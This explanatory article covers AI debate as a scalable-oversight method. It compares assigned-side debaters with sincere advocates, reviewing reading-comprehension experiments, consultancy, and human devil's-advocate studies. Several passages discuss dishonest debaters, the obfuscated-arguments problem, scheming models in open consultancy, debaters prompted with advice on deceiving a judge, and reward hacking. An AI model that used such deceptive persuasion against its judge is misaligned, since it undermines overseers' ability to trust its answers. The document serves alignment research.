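# AI debate between experts who argue what they believe and debaters who are assigned a side

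## What judged debate is, and what it means for a model to argue its belief

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue about the same question before a judge. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right, or whether one particular answer is right. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as a reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code, logic puzzles, images and moral questions.

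The experiments differ in who decides what each debater argues for. In many of them, the experimenter gives each debater an assigned side, an answer to defend regardless of what it would have answered itself. In others, a debater defends its sincere position, the answer it gives when asked the question directly. A verdict is useful only if the arguments carry some information about the truth, and it is not obvious which arrangement provides more.

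### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards answers for sounding true, whether or not they are (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*).

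*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, a hypothetical AI agent carrying out a social science research project. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up whichever was most surprising. Nobody has told it not to do this, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate directly.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways round this limit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, define it as finding training methods that use the growing abilities of AI systems to help people give those same systems accurate feedback. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance on others that they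 can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to notice unless someone points them out. That criticism may itself be mistaken in a way that someone else has to point out, which leads to a debate between two capable opponents.

### The game of 2018

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
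2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training maximises each agent's chance of winning.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

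Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge would side with Bob at first, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without anyone listing every consideration for and against each place. The hope is that when both players are strong, the line they choose is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go masters is better by watching one game and counting the score.

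The 2018 paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this premise holds, debate should favour the truth. Suppose Alice opens with a bad answer. Bob wins if he can find a better one, or a flaw that the judge will recognise. A bad opening therefore loses to a strong opponent, so Alice's best strategy is to give an answer that survives every objection. Bob faces the same pressure. At equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone, both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

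The mathematical version replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads the exchange and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice can win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement that no reply can overturn. Every further round adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". A judge who only checks single answers can handle the problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers think it is far larger.

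Counting primes shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a part where her count is wrong. After about as many rounds as the huge number has binary digits, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Since Bob can expose any wrong total this way, Alice is safe only if she starts with the true one.

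### Honesty as a result of the game

This argument assumes that training has made Alice and Bob good at winning, and it derives honesty as the winning strategy. It doesn't assume that they are sincere or refer to what they believe. Irving and colleagues stress that "no one is forced to lie" in their game, since each agent picks what to argue for. They also admit that training a system to be maximally convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Rewarding both agents whenever both are honest could fail, because the trainer has no prior definition of honesty to apply and the agents could settle on lies that are consistent with each other. Debate instead keeps Alice honest by rewarding her opponent for exposing her lies.

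Researchers first assigned sides as a way to test debate. In a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues made one agent honest and the other a liar, because if the honest agent beats any liar, honesty must be the best strategy. For human debaters, they recommended assigning sides at random, because two people might both prefer to tell the truth, and then the experiment would test nothing.

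The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie can fail in several ways. Judges may cling to what they already believed. Training may cycle, because two honest agents stop practising how to expose lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the original framework also assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Real debaters can't do this, and a dishonest one can quickly build an argument whose flaw its opponent has no quick way to find. Where this happens, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem, lying is easier than refuting the lie.

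Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, though these cover a limited class of problems. Li and colleagues' protocol goes further by letting Bob object that a claim is too fragile. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when no majority does. She must then have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random among those she counted as support, he finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore make Alice lose for relying on such a narrow margin. Under this protocol honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the opponent does, but only for questions that break down into sub-claims that don't depend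 on such narrow margins.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe. One of its four key claims is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters whose training against the judge has converged. Most experiments instead prompt existing models to debate, so the incentive to win has had no chance to make them honest. A debater in these experiments argues for the truth only because the experimenter assigned it the true answer or because the true answer was already its own answer.

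### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

To find out whether a second debater adds anything, experimenters need a format with only one. Michael and colleagues called theirs consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and then the judge decides. In their version, the consultant has a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person relies on one expert who may be misleading them. It also means the judge starts with the same even odds as in a debate between a right and a wrong answer.

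Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose, so the same judge would be right as often as the consultant, which for a strong model can be most of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer the open version because it doesn't lower the judge's accuracy by forcing consultants to argue for false answers, although it still lacks a critic.

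"The answer it would choose itself" can mean the answer the consultant believes, which is how Kenton and colleagues use it, or the answer it can most easily make convincing. A model might choose the second kind if it were trained as *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) describes. That proposal, which gave the format its name, considers models that might be scheming against their overseers and requires training to make their answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Roger raised this point in the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where he asked whether arguing for the side one believes is still the best strategy when training rewards only persuasion.

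### What counts as a model's belief

Debate experiments with an answer key tend to call the debater who holds the correct answer "honest" and the other one "dishonest". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that this differs from the ordinary sense of lying, which is asserting something you believe to be false. A model that believes a wrong answer and is assigned to defend it is not lying. It may argue just as well as its opponent, and the disadvantage that liars are supposed to have then doesn't help the judge.

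There is no settled way to determine what a language model believes, so experimenters use the answer it gives when asked directly, outside a debate. Kenton and colleagues accept that answer as given. Carro and colleagues were stricter. They asked each question five times and took the most frequent reply, then reworded the question and discarded it if any of their four models changed its answer. Of 300 moral and opinion questions, 145 remained. Because a change by one model was enough to remove a question, each model was more stable than that figure implies. Still, a single reply to one wording may be closer to a random choice than to a conviction, so it is better to treat a model's belief as a direct answer that holds up under repetition and rewording.

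Even then, the measure leaves a lot out. It does not capture the model's confidence unless the experimenter also looks at how much the repeated answers vary. It cannot distinguish an answer that reflects the model's internal representation of the matter from a verbal habit or a reply that suits whoever is asking. It also does not show which side the model would choose to defend before a particular judge, so Carro and colleagues ask that separately. Finally, it records only the model's answer before the debate. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, do not let debaters switch positions midway, so a model whose answer would have changed after reading the other side's case must keep defending the old one.

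### From assigned sides to free choice

In the strictest format, debaters can't choose which answer to defend. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so the judge knows that exactly one answer is correct.

In open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced, one of the two debaters chooses its side. This debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked directly. The antagonist has to defend the opposite answer, so it argues for a wrong answer whenever the protagonist is right.

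In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) ask pairs of models the same questions about images and stage debates only on those where the two disagree (the disagreement set). Each model argues for its own answer, so neither has to play a role, and the format extends easily to questions with more than two possible answers. However, when both models make the same mistake, no debate takes place and the judge never sees the mistake.

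Elasky and Nakasako dropped the requirement that the debaters disagree in a 2026 experiment on code and logic puzzles. Each debater may propose any solution, and the judge may accept both or reject both. They did this partly to avoid training models to argue for wrong positions on purpose. Their format is perhaps the closest of these to the 2018 game, in which the debaters could also give the same answer, but one of them always had to win.

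In proposer-critic debate, only one model offers a solution, and the judge rules on it. The second model criticises the solution or, in Elasky and colleagues' version, decides for itself whether to agree. Whether this is still debate is open to dispute. A commenter on Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, who had worked on zero-sum debate, wrote that the format sounded more like a grader with scaffolding and that oversight research ought to test the adversarial case. The reply conceded that the format was not adversarial.

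A prompt can also let a critic argue what it believes while the reward still favors arguing against the proposer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws. But the critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the proposer's share of the judge's votes, so a critic that confirms a correct solution and convinces the judge earns nothing.

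All these formats differ from what the literature calls multi-agent debate, which typically has no weaker judge to convince. Instead, several models usually answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds until they converge. However, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, found no agreed definition of the term, and some versions do include a judge.

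## Debaters given a side: the reading-comprehension experiments

The standard way to test judged debate comes from two experiments on the same collection of short stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as the main debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced them with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both experiments assigned each debater a side, regardless of how the debater interpreted the story.

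### A story the judge can't read

The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset that tests whether readers have understood a long text. Both teams used its science fiction stories, which average about 28,000 characters. They chose questions that careful readers answered correctly but most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. QuALITY offers four answers to each question. The teams kept only the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had marked as most plausible.

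The debaters can read the story, but the judge can't. Because the story is fiction, general knowledge rarely helps, and in 91 per cent of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. The judge sees the text only through the debaters' quotations, which software marks as verified if they match the story. Debaters can still leave out an awkward passage or misinterpret one, but they can't pass off an invented sentence as part of the story.

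Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Each speech could run to 750 characters, with up to 250 of quotation. After each round the judge put a probability on each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ended up 90 per cent sure of the correct answer lost about 0.15 points, and one who was 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer lost about 3.3. Bluffing confidence was therefore a bad strategy. The experimenters also held back each speech until both were in, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write.

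Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of the debates between people and 74 per cent of the consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. Earlier experiments on the same dataset had found no benefit from debate, but their debates ended after one or two turns and the judge could skim the text.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 kept reusing the same quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points.

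### Language models that argue better

Khan and colleagues improved the debaters without training them. In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The human judges were 21 non-experts. The model judges were as capable as the debaters but couldn't see the story.

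| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy for both kinds of judge. Letting human judges put questions to the debaters made no difference to their accuracy in debate.

The result depends heavily on the hidden text. On nine of ten ordinary benchmarks, where no information was hidden, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Verified quotations also matter. Model judges were more accurate when the debaters could only quote, and less accurate when they could only make arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can bring checkable facts to a judge who lacks them, but much weaker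 evidence that debate helps when the difficulty is in the reasoning.

### Why experimenters assign the sides

Michael and colleagues assigned sides so that one debater would always defend the correct answer. If both debaters had chosen their own sides, they might have agreed on the wrong answer. With one debater on each side, a wrong verdict means that the arguments or the judge failed.

In 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people, the debater with the correct answer had failed to present important evidence. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 52 per cent of mistakes, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. More skilful debaters should leave out important evidence less often, but more skilful consultants should be better at withholding it. Being assigned the correct answer doesn't guarantee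 that a debater will defend it honestly, and at least one decided that lying was the best way to win.

Random assignment also starts the judge at even odds in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two measures the value of having an opponent rather than the expert's reliability.

The design has a further use, which is to separate persuasiveness from being right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater's raw win rate partly reflects the luck of the draw. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each pairing twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results:

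average win rate = ½ (win rate defending answer 1 + win rate defending answer 2).

A debater that scores above one half is more persuasive than its opponent. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so developers could use it on questions whose answers nobody can check. If debaters picked their own answers, a model might win often because it argued well or because it understood the story better, and developers couldn't tell which from the win rate.

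Khan and colleagues used this measure in a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts.

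### What the choice of a side tells the judge

Adhikari and Lapata object that assigned debate amounts to role-playing and works poorly with more than two candidate answers. The role-playing objection is more basic. A model assigned to defend one answer would have defended the opposite answer if assigned that side, so a knowledgeable expert's defense of an answer is no reason to believe it.

How much the judge loses by this is easy to calculate. Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, and the judge has no preference between them. When the judge learns that an expert is defending X, the odds on X become

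P(expert defends X, if X is right) : P(expert defends X, if Y is right).

If the side is assigned at random, the expert has a one-half probability of defending a given answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so the odds that it is right stay at 1:1, however much the expert knows. If the expert instead defends the answer it believes, and is right 80 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct, the odds become 0.8:0.2, or 4:1, before it offers any argument.

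Arguments can then shift the odds further. If a debate's arguments are three times as likely to arise when X is right as when Y is right, they turn odds of 1:1 into 3:1. They would turn 4:1 into 12:1, provided they contain something the expert's choice didn't already reflect.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent with debate, or from odds of 1.5:1 to about 7:1 of being right. Since the debaters' assigned sides gave no clue to the correct answer, the whole improvement must have come from the arguments and quotations. Model judges went from roughly even odds to about 3:1. But a model that could read the story answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, which is about 12:1. A judge who asked such a model for its answer and believed it would have done better than one who read the debate.

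The advantage of sincerity shrinks when two sincere experts disagree. Suppose one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. The better expert is right and the weaker one wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A judge who knows which expert is better should therefore favour that expert's answer by about 2.7:1. If both experts are right 80 per cent of the time, the two probabilities are 0.16 each and the odds are 1:1. The judge then learns nothing from which side each expert chose and has only the arguments to go on, as in assigned debate.

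Real models' errors aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

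Shared errors change the calculation in a slightly surprising way. Let c be the probability that both experts are wrong. For the 80 and 60 per cent experts, the odds on the better one when they disagree are

(0.4 − c) : (0.2 − c).

If the two experts' errors are independent, c is 0.08 and the odds are 2.7:1, as above. If their errors overlap more and c rises to 0.15, the odds become 0.25:0.05, or 5:1. The experts then disagree less often, but each disagreement is stronger evidence for the better expert. If the two are equally good, the odds stay at 1:1 however much their errors overlap.

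Shared errors make agreement between experts weaker evidence that they are right. Two independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 16:1. If c, the probability that both are wrong, is 0.15, the odds are only 5:1. A system that holds a debate when experts disagree and accepts the answer when they agree is therefore most exposed to shared errors on the questions it doesn't debate.

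### The case against trusting the expert

One reply to the arbitrary-advocacy objection is that a judge who can rely on the expert's choice of side may stop evaluating the arguments. Such a judge never catches the expert's errors, which is the purpose of having a judge. When sides are assigned at random, a judge who agrees with a debater without evaluating the arguments does no better than guessing.

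Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also point out that randomly assigning sides lets an experiment test right and wrong experts with equal statistical power. In 100 consultancies with an assigned side, the expert argues for a wrong answer in about 50. If experts instead argue what they believe and are right 80 per cent of the time, they argue for a wrong answer in only about 20, and these cases matter most for oversight.

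Deference would also ruin the verdict as a training signal. *Open consultancy*, which argues for letting experts choose their side, acknowledges this. If the judge always defers to the expert, the expert receives the full reward whatever it says, and further training can't improve it. The paper proposes that the judge ignore the expert's choice and rate the argument as if the side had been assigned at random. One commenter on the proposal suggested concentrating supervision on cases where the expert errs, but noted that this might just push the starting odds back towards 50/50.

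A more serious problem with the 4:1 figure is that it assumes the expert reports what it believes. An expert might be right 80 per cent of the time on questions that people can check and mislead them on the rest. When sides are assigned, the odds that an expert's side is correct are 1:1 whatever its motives, so the judge can't gain false confidence from which side it argues.

Michael and colleagues make a similar point with a comparison to courts. In an adversarial system, an advocate for each side tries to win within the rules, while in an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. An AI system could play the magistrate only if something gave it an incentive to seek the truth, and debate is supposed to solve the problem of finding such an incentive.

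Even so, assigning sides removes the judge's reason to defer to a debater, so it can't show how judges would cope when they have one. In practice, people will often know or guess which answer a model favours. Recchia and colleagues tested that situation with 192 people, using questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. A format that works when both debaters are equally likely to be right may therefore work less well when the judge has good reason to trust one of them.

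### Models that argue badly for what is false

Assigned debate tests the judge properly only if the debater with the wrong answer makes the best case it can. Current chat models may not do this, because developers have trained them to be honest and helpful.

In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13 per cent of the time. Judges were better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answers (87 per cent) than at accepting its right ones (74 per cent). They may have learned more from its clumsy defences of wrong answers than from its competent defences of right ones.

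Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. On exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a debater might construct a flawed proof and then point out the flaw. Prompt changes didn't solve this, which is one reason the team chose long stories with a plausible wrong answer, where a debater can nearly always find something to quote. Even so, a small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on a further 3 per cent of the questions.

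Concessions make the results look better than they are. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater assigned the wrong answer its own prompt, with advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. If it always conceded, the judge would be right every time and the experiment would have shown nothing about debate. The judge would be relying on the model's sincere position despite its assigned role, and that position would be worthless as evidence whenever the model was mistaken. The team therefore gave both debaters the same prompt and tuned it for persuasiveness on both sides rather than for judge accuracy.

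This weakens the finding that models argue better for the truth. They may do so because the truth is easier to defend, as the theory of debate requires, or because their training left them poor at defending anything else. Optimisation helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, which suggests that training played some part. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models had more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers. In debate, though, optimisation widened the advantage of the correct answer, which is hard to explain by the effects of training alone. The question remains open because picking the best of 16 drafts can only select from what an honesty-trained model would write. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

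### Assigned debate in 2026

Researchers have since tested assigned debate on questions about which judges already hold opinions, rather than only on hidden stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue both sides of factual claims about COVID-19 to judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy, which uses a single advocate, lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time.

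*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) built on that study. The team wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with each copy defending one statement. The judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The team relied on the debater being more capable than the model judges, and on the human judges not being experts, rather than on hidden text.

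The experimenters also worried that models tuned to be truthful would use loose wording to drift towards the same position while appearing to oppose each other. To prevent this, they required each debater to argue consistently with a broader true or false view of the topic. In a debate about supersonic aviation, for example, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that the policy dealt with exploratory research. A debater assigned the false statement had to argue as though supersonic aircraft had never existed, so it couldn't retreat to a vague account of the policy that its opponent could also accept. However, the rule commits one debater to a larger falsehood than the question requires, which may make its case either easier or harder to believe.

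Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant improvement, but more than two in five judges still chose the false statement. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy at 51.25 per cent before and 48.75 per cent after. Starting accuracy was low partly because the team arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false view of the topic. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

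Results for model judges were mixed:

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. When the team prompted the judges in advance with a true or false view of the topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by about 7 and 10 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't.

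Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so an assigned opponent could teach them little but could still mislead them. This fits the earlier experiments, in which model judges who couldn't read the story started near chance and improved a great deal. Their explanation doesn't account for Gemma-3-4B, which got much worse despite having plenty of room to improve. The team suspects that the smaller models were too weak to evaluate the arguments, and such a judge can lose accuracy even though one debater is always defending the truth.

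## Assigned and sincere advocates among people

People also argue for sides they didn't choose, and psychologists have compared them directly with people who argue what they believe. An assigned critic is usually called a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and dropped it in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it asked Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Her experiments tested whether listeners respond differently to appointed and sincere critics who make exactly the same arguments.

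### The same arguments from two kinds of dissenter

Nemeth began the first experiment in 1998 with three graduate students. They seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and had them communicate by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Pretests had shown that people would favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

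The experimenters, not the other people at the table, had written all the messages on each screen in advance. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two of the others agreed with her. In one condition, the remaining person agreed too. In the other two conditions, that person argued for high compensation, in one as a real opinion and in the other because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

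Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The team counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases of what the participant had read, and noted whether they supported the participant's position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most original thoughts and considered the two sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the position they already held. They seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right, although a devil's advocate is meant to do the opposite.

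Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at whether it matters what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed in the same dissenting comments each time. The groups differed only in what they knew about her:

- She was a sincere dissenter.
- She was a devil's advocate, and nobody knew her own view.
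- She was a devil's advocate who was known to disagree with what she was arguing.
- She was a devil's advocate who was known to believe what she was arguing.

Afterwards the participants proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the team counted the solutions and rated their quality. Only the sincere dissenter improved the results, and the three devil's advocates did equally badly.

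Surprisingly, being appointed as devil's advocate removed the benefit of sincere dissent even when the advocate believed her own case. Listeners knew that she held the same belief as the sincere dissenter, and she gave the same reasons for it. If they valued sincere dissent only as evidence that someone had looked at the problem and reached a different conclusion, she should have been just as useful.

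Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone they know is acting, partly because they can't persuade an actor to change her position. A sincere dissenter also shows courage by holding out against a majority, which makes the others consider that they may be wrong. Nemeth compared the effect to "a smack on the head" in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Her explanation is plausible, but the experiments that established the difference between the two kinds of critic didn't test the reason for it.

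They also didn't measure whether anyone reached the right answer. There is no correct sum to award for pain and suffering, and listing more good solutions doesn't show that someone would choose correctly between two. Nemeth stresses that sincere dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That may help a committee looking for ideas, but a mistaken dissenter could make a judge who already favours the right answer less likely to choose it.

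### The evidence for appointed critics

Management researchers began studying appointed critics in 1969, and many of their findings were favourable. They mostly tested two techniques. A devil's advocate attacks a proposed plan, much like the critic in proposer-critic debate. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a rival plan, which is closer to a debate with assigned sides.

Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research showed both techniques improve group performance compared with expert-based approaches without conflict. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while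 the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry.

These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. But her second experiment found no significant benefit from any of the devil's advocates. One possible reason is that her scripts fixed what the critic could say. A critic with more freedom can draw out facts that the group has overlooked.

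In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave teams a mystery in which each member had a clue that nobody else had, and the team needed all the clues to find the best answer. In some teams, they asked one member to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions and probing the others' reasoning. Roberto (2012) reported that these teams did much better than teams without a devil's advocate. Similarly, in the reading experiments, the benefit of assigned debate was clearest when the debaters could show the judge parts of a hidden text.

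*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared appointed critics with real disagreement in unscripted discussions. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others they were split. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement counteracted this better than a devil's advocate did. This agrees with Nemeth's result, but the study can't isolate the effect of sincerity, because the discussions were unscripted and the real dissenters may have had better arguments.

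The two kinds of dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups repeatedly decide how to divide money between two options. People in this situation often stick with a losing choice or put even more money into it. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

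### Assigned debaters who come to believe their side

Being assigned a side can affect the advocate as well as the listeners. Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing a case against each stock they have decided to buy. She considers this about as close to real dissent as an exercise can get, because the writers start to see the weaknesses of their own decision.

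Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people come to believe a position because they had to argue for it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied this at four international debating competitions, two held in person and two online, with 473 debaters and 19 motions. The organisers assigned sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic, before a debate of about an hour. Everyone knew the assignment was random, so no debater could take it as a hint about which side was right.

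The team surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after they had prepared for each debate, and again after the debate but before the results. It measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, where the truth would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area.
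- **Confidence.** Debaters gave the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the debates taking place in other rooms. This measured how strong they thought the case was, rather than how well they expected to argue it.
- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause was linked to the motion.

The team paid debaters for accurate probabilities. A debater who reported a probability of r per cent won a cash prize with probability

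1 − (R − r/100)²,

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, reporting one's real belief gives the best chance of winning. Someone who is 70 per cent sure and says so has a 79 per cent chance of the prize, but claiming certainty would cut that to 70 per cent.

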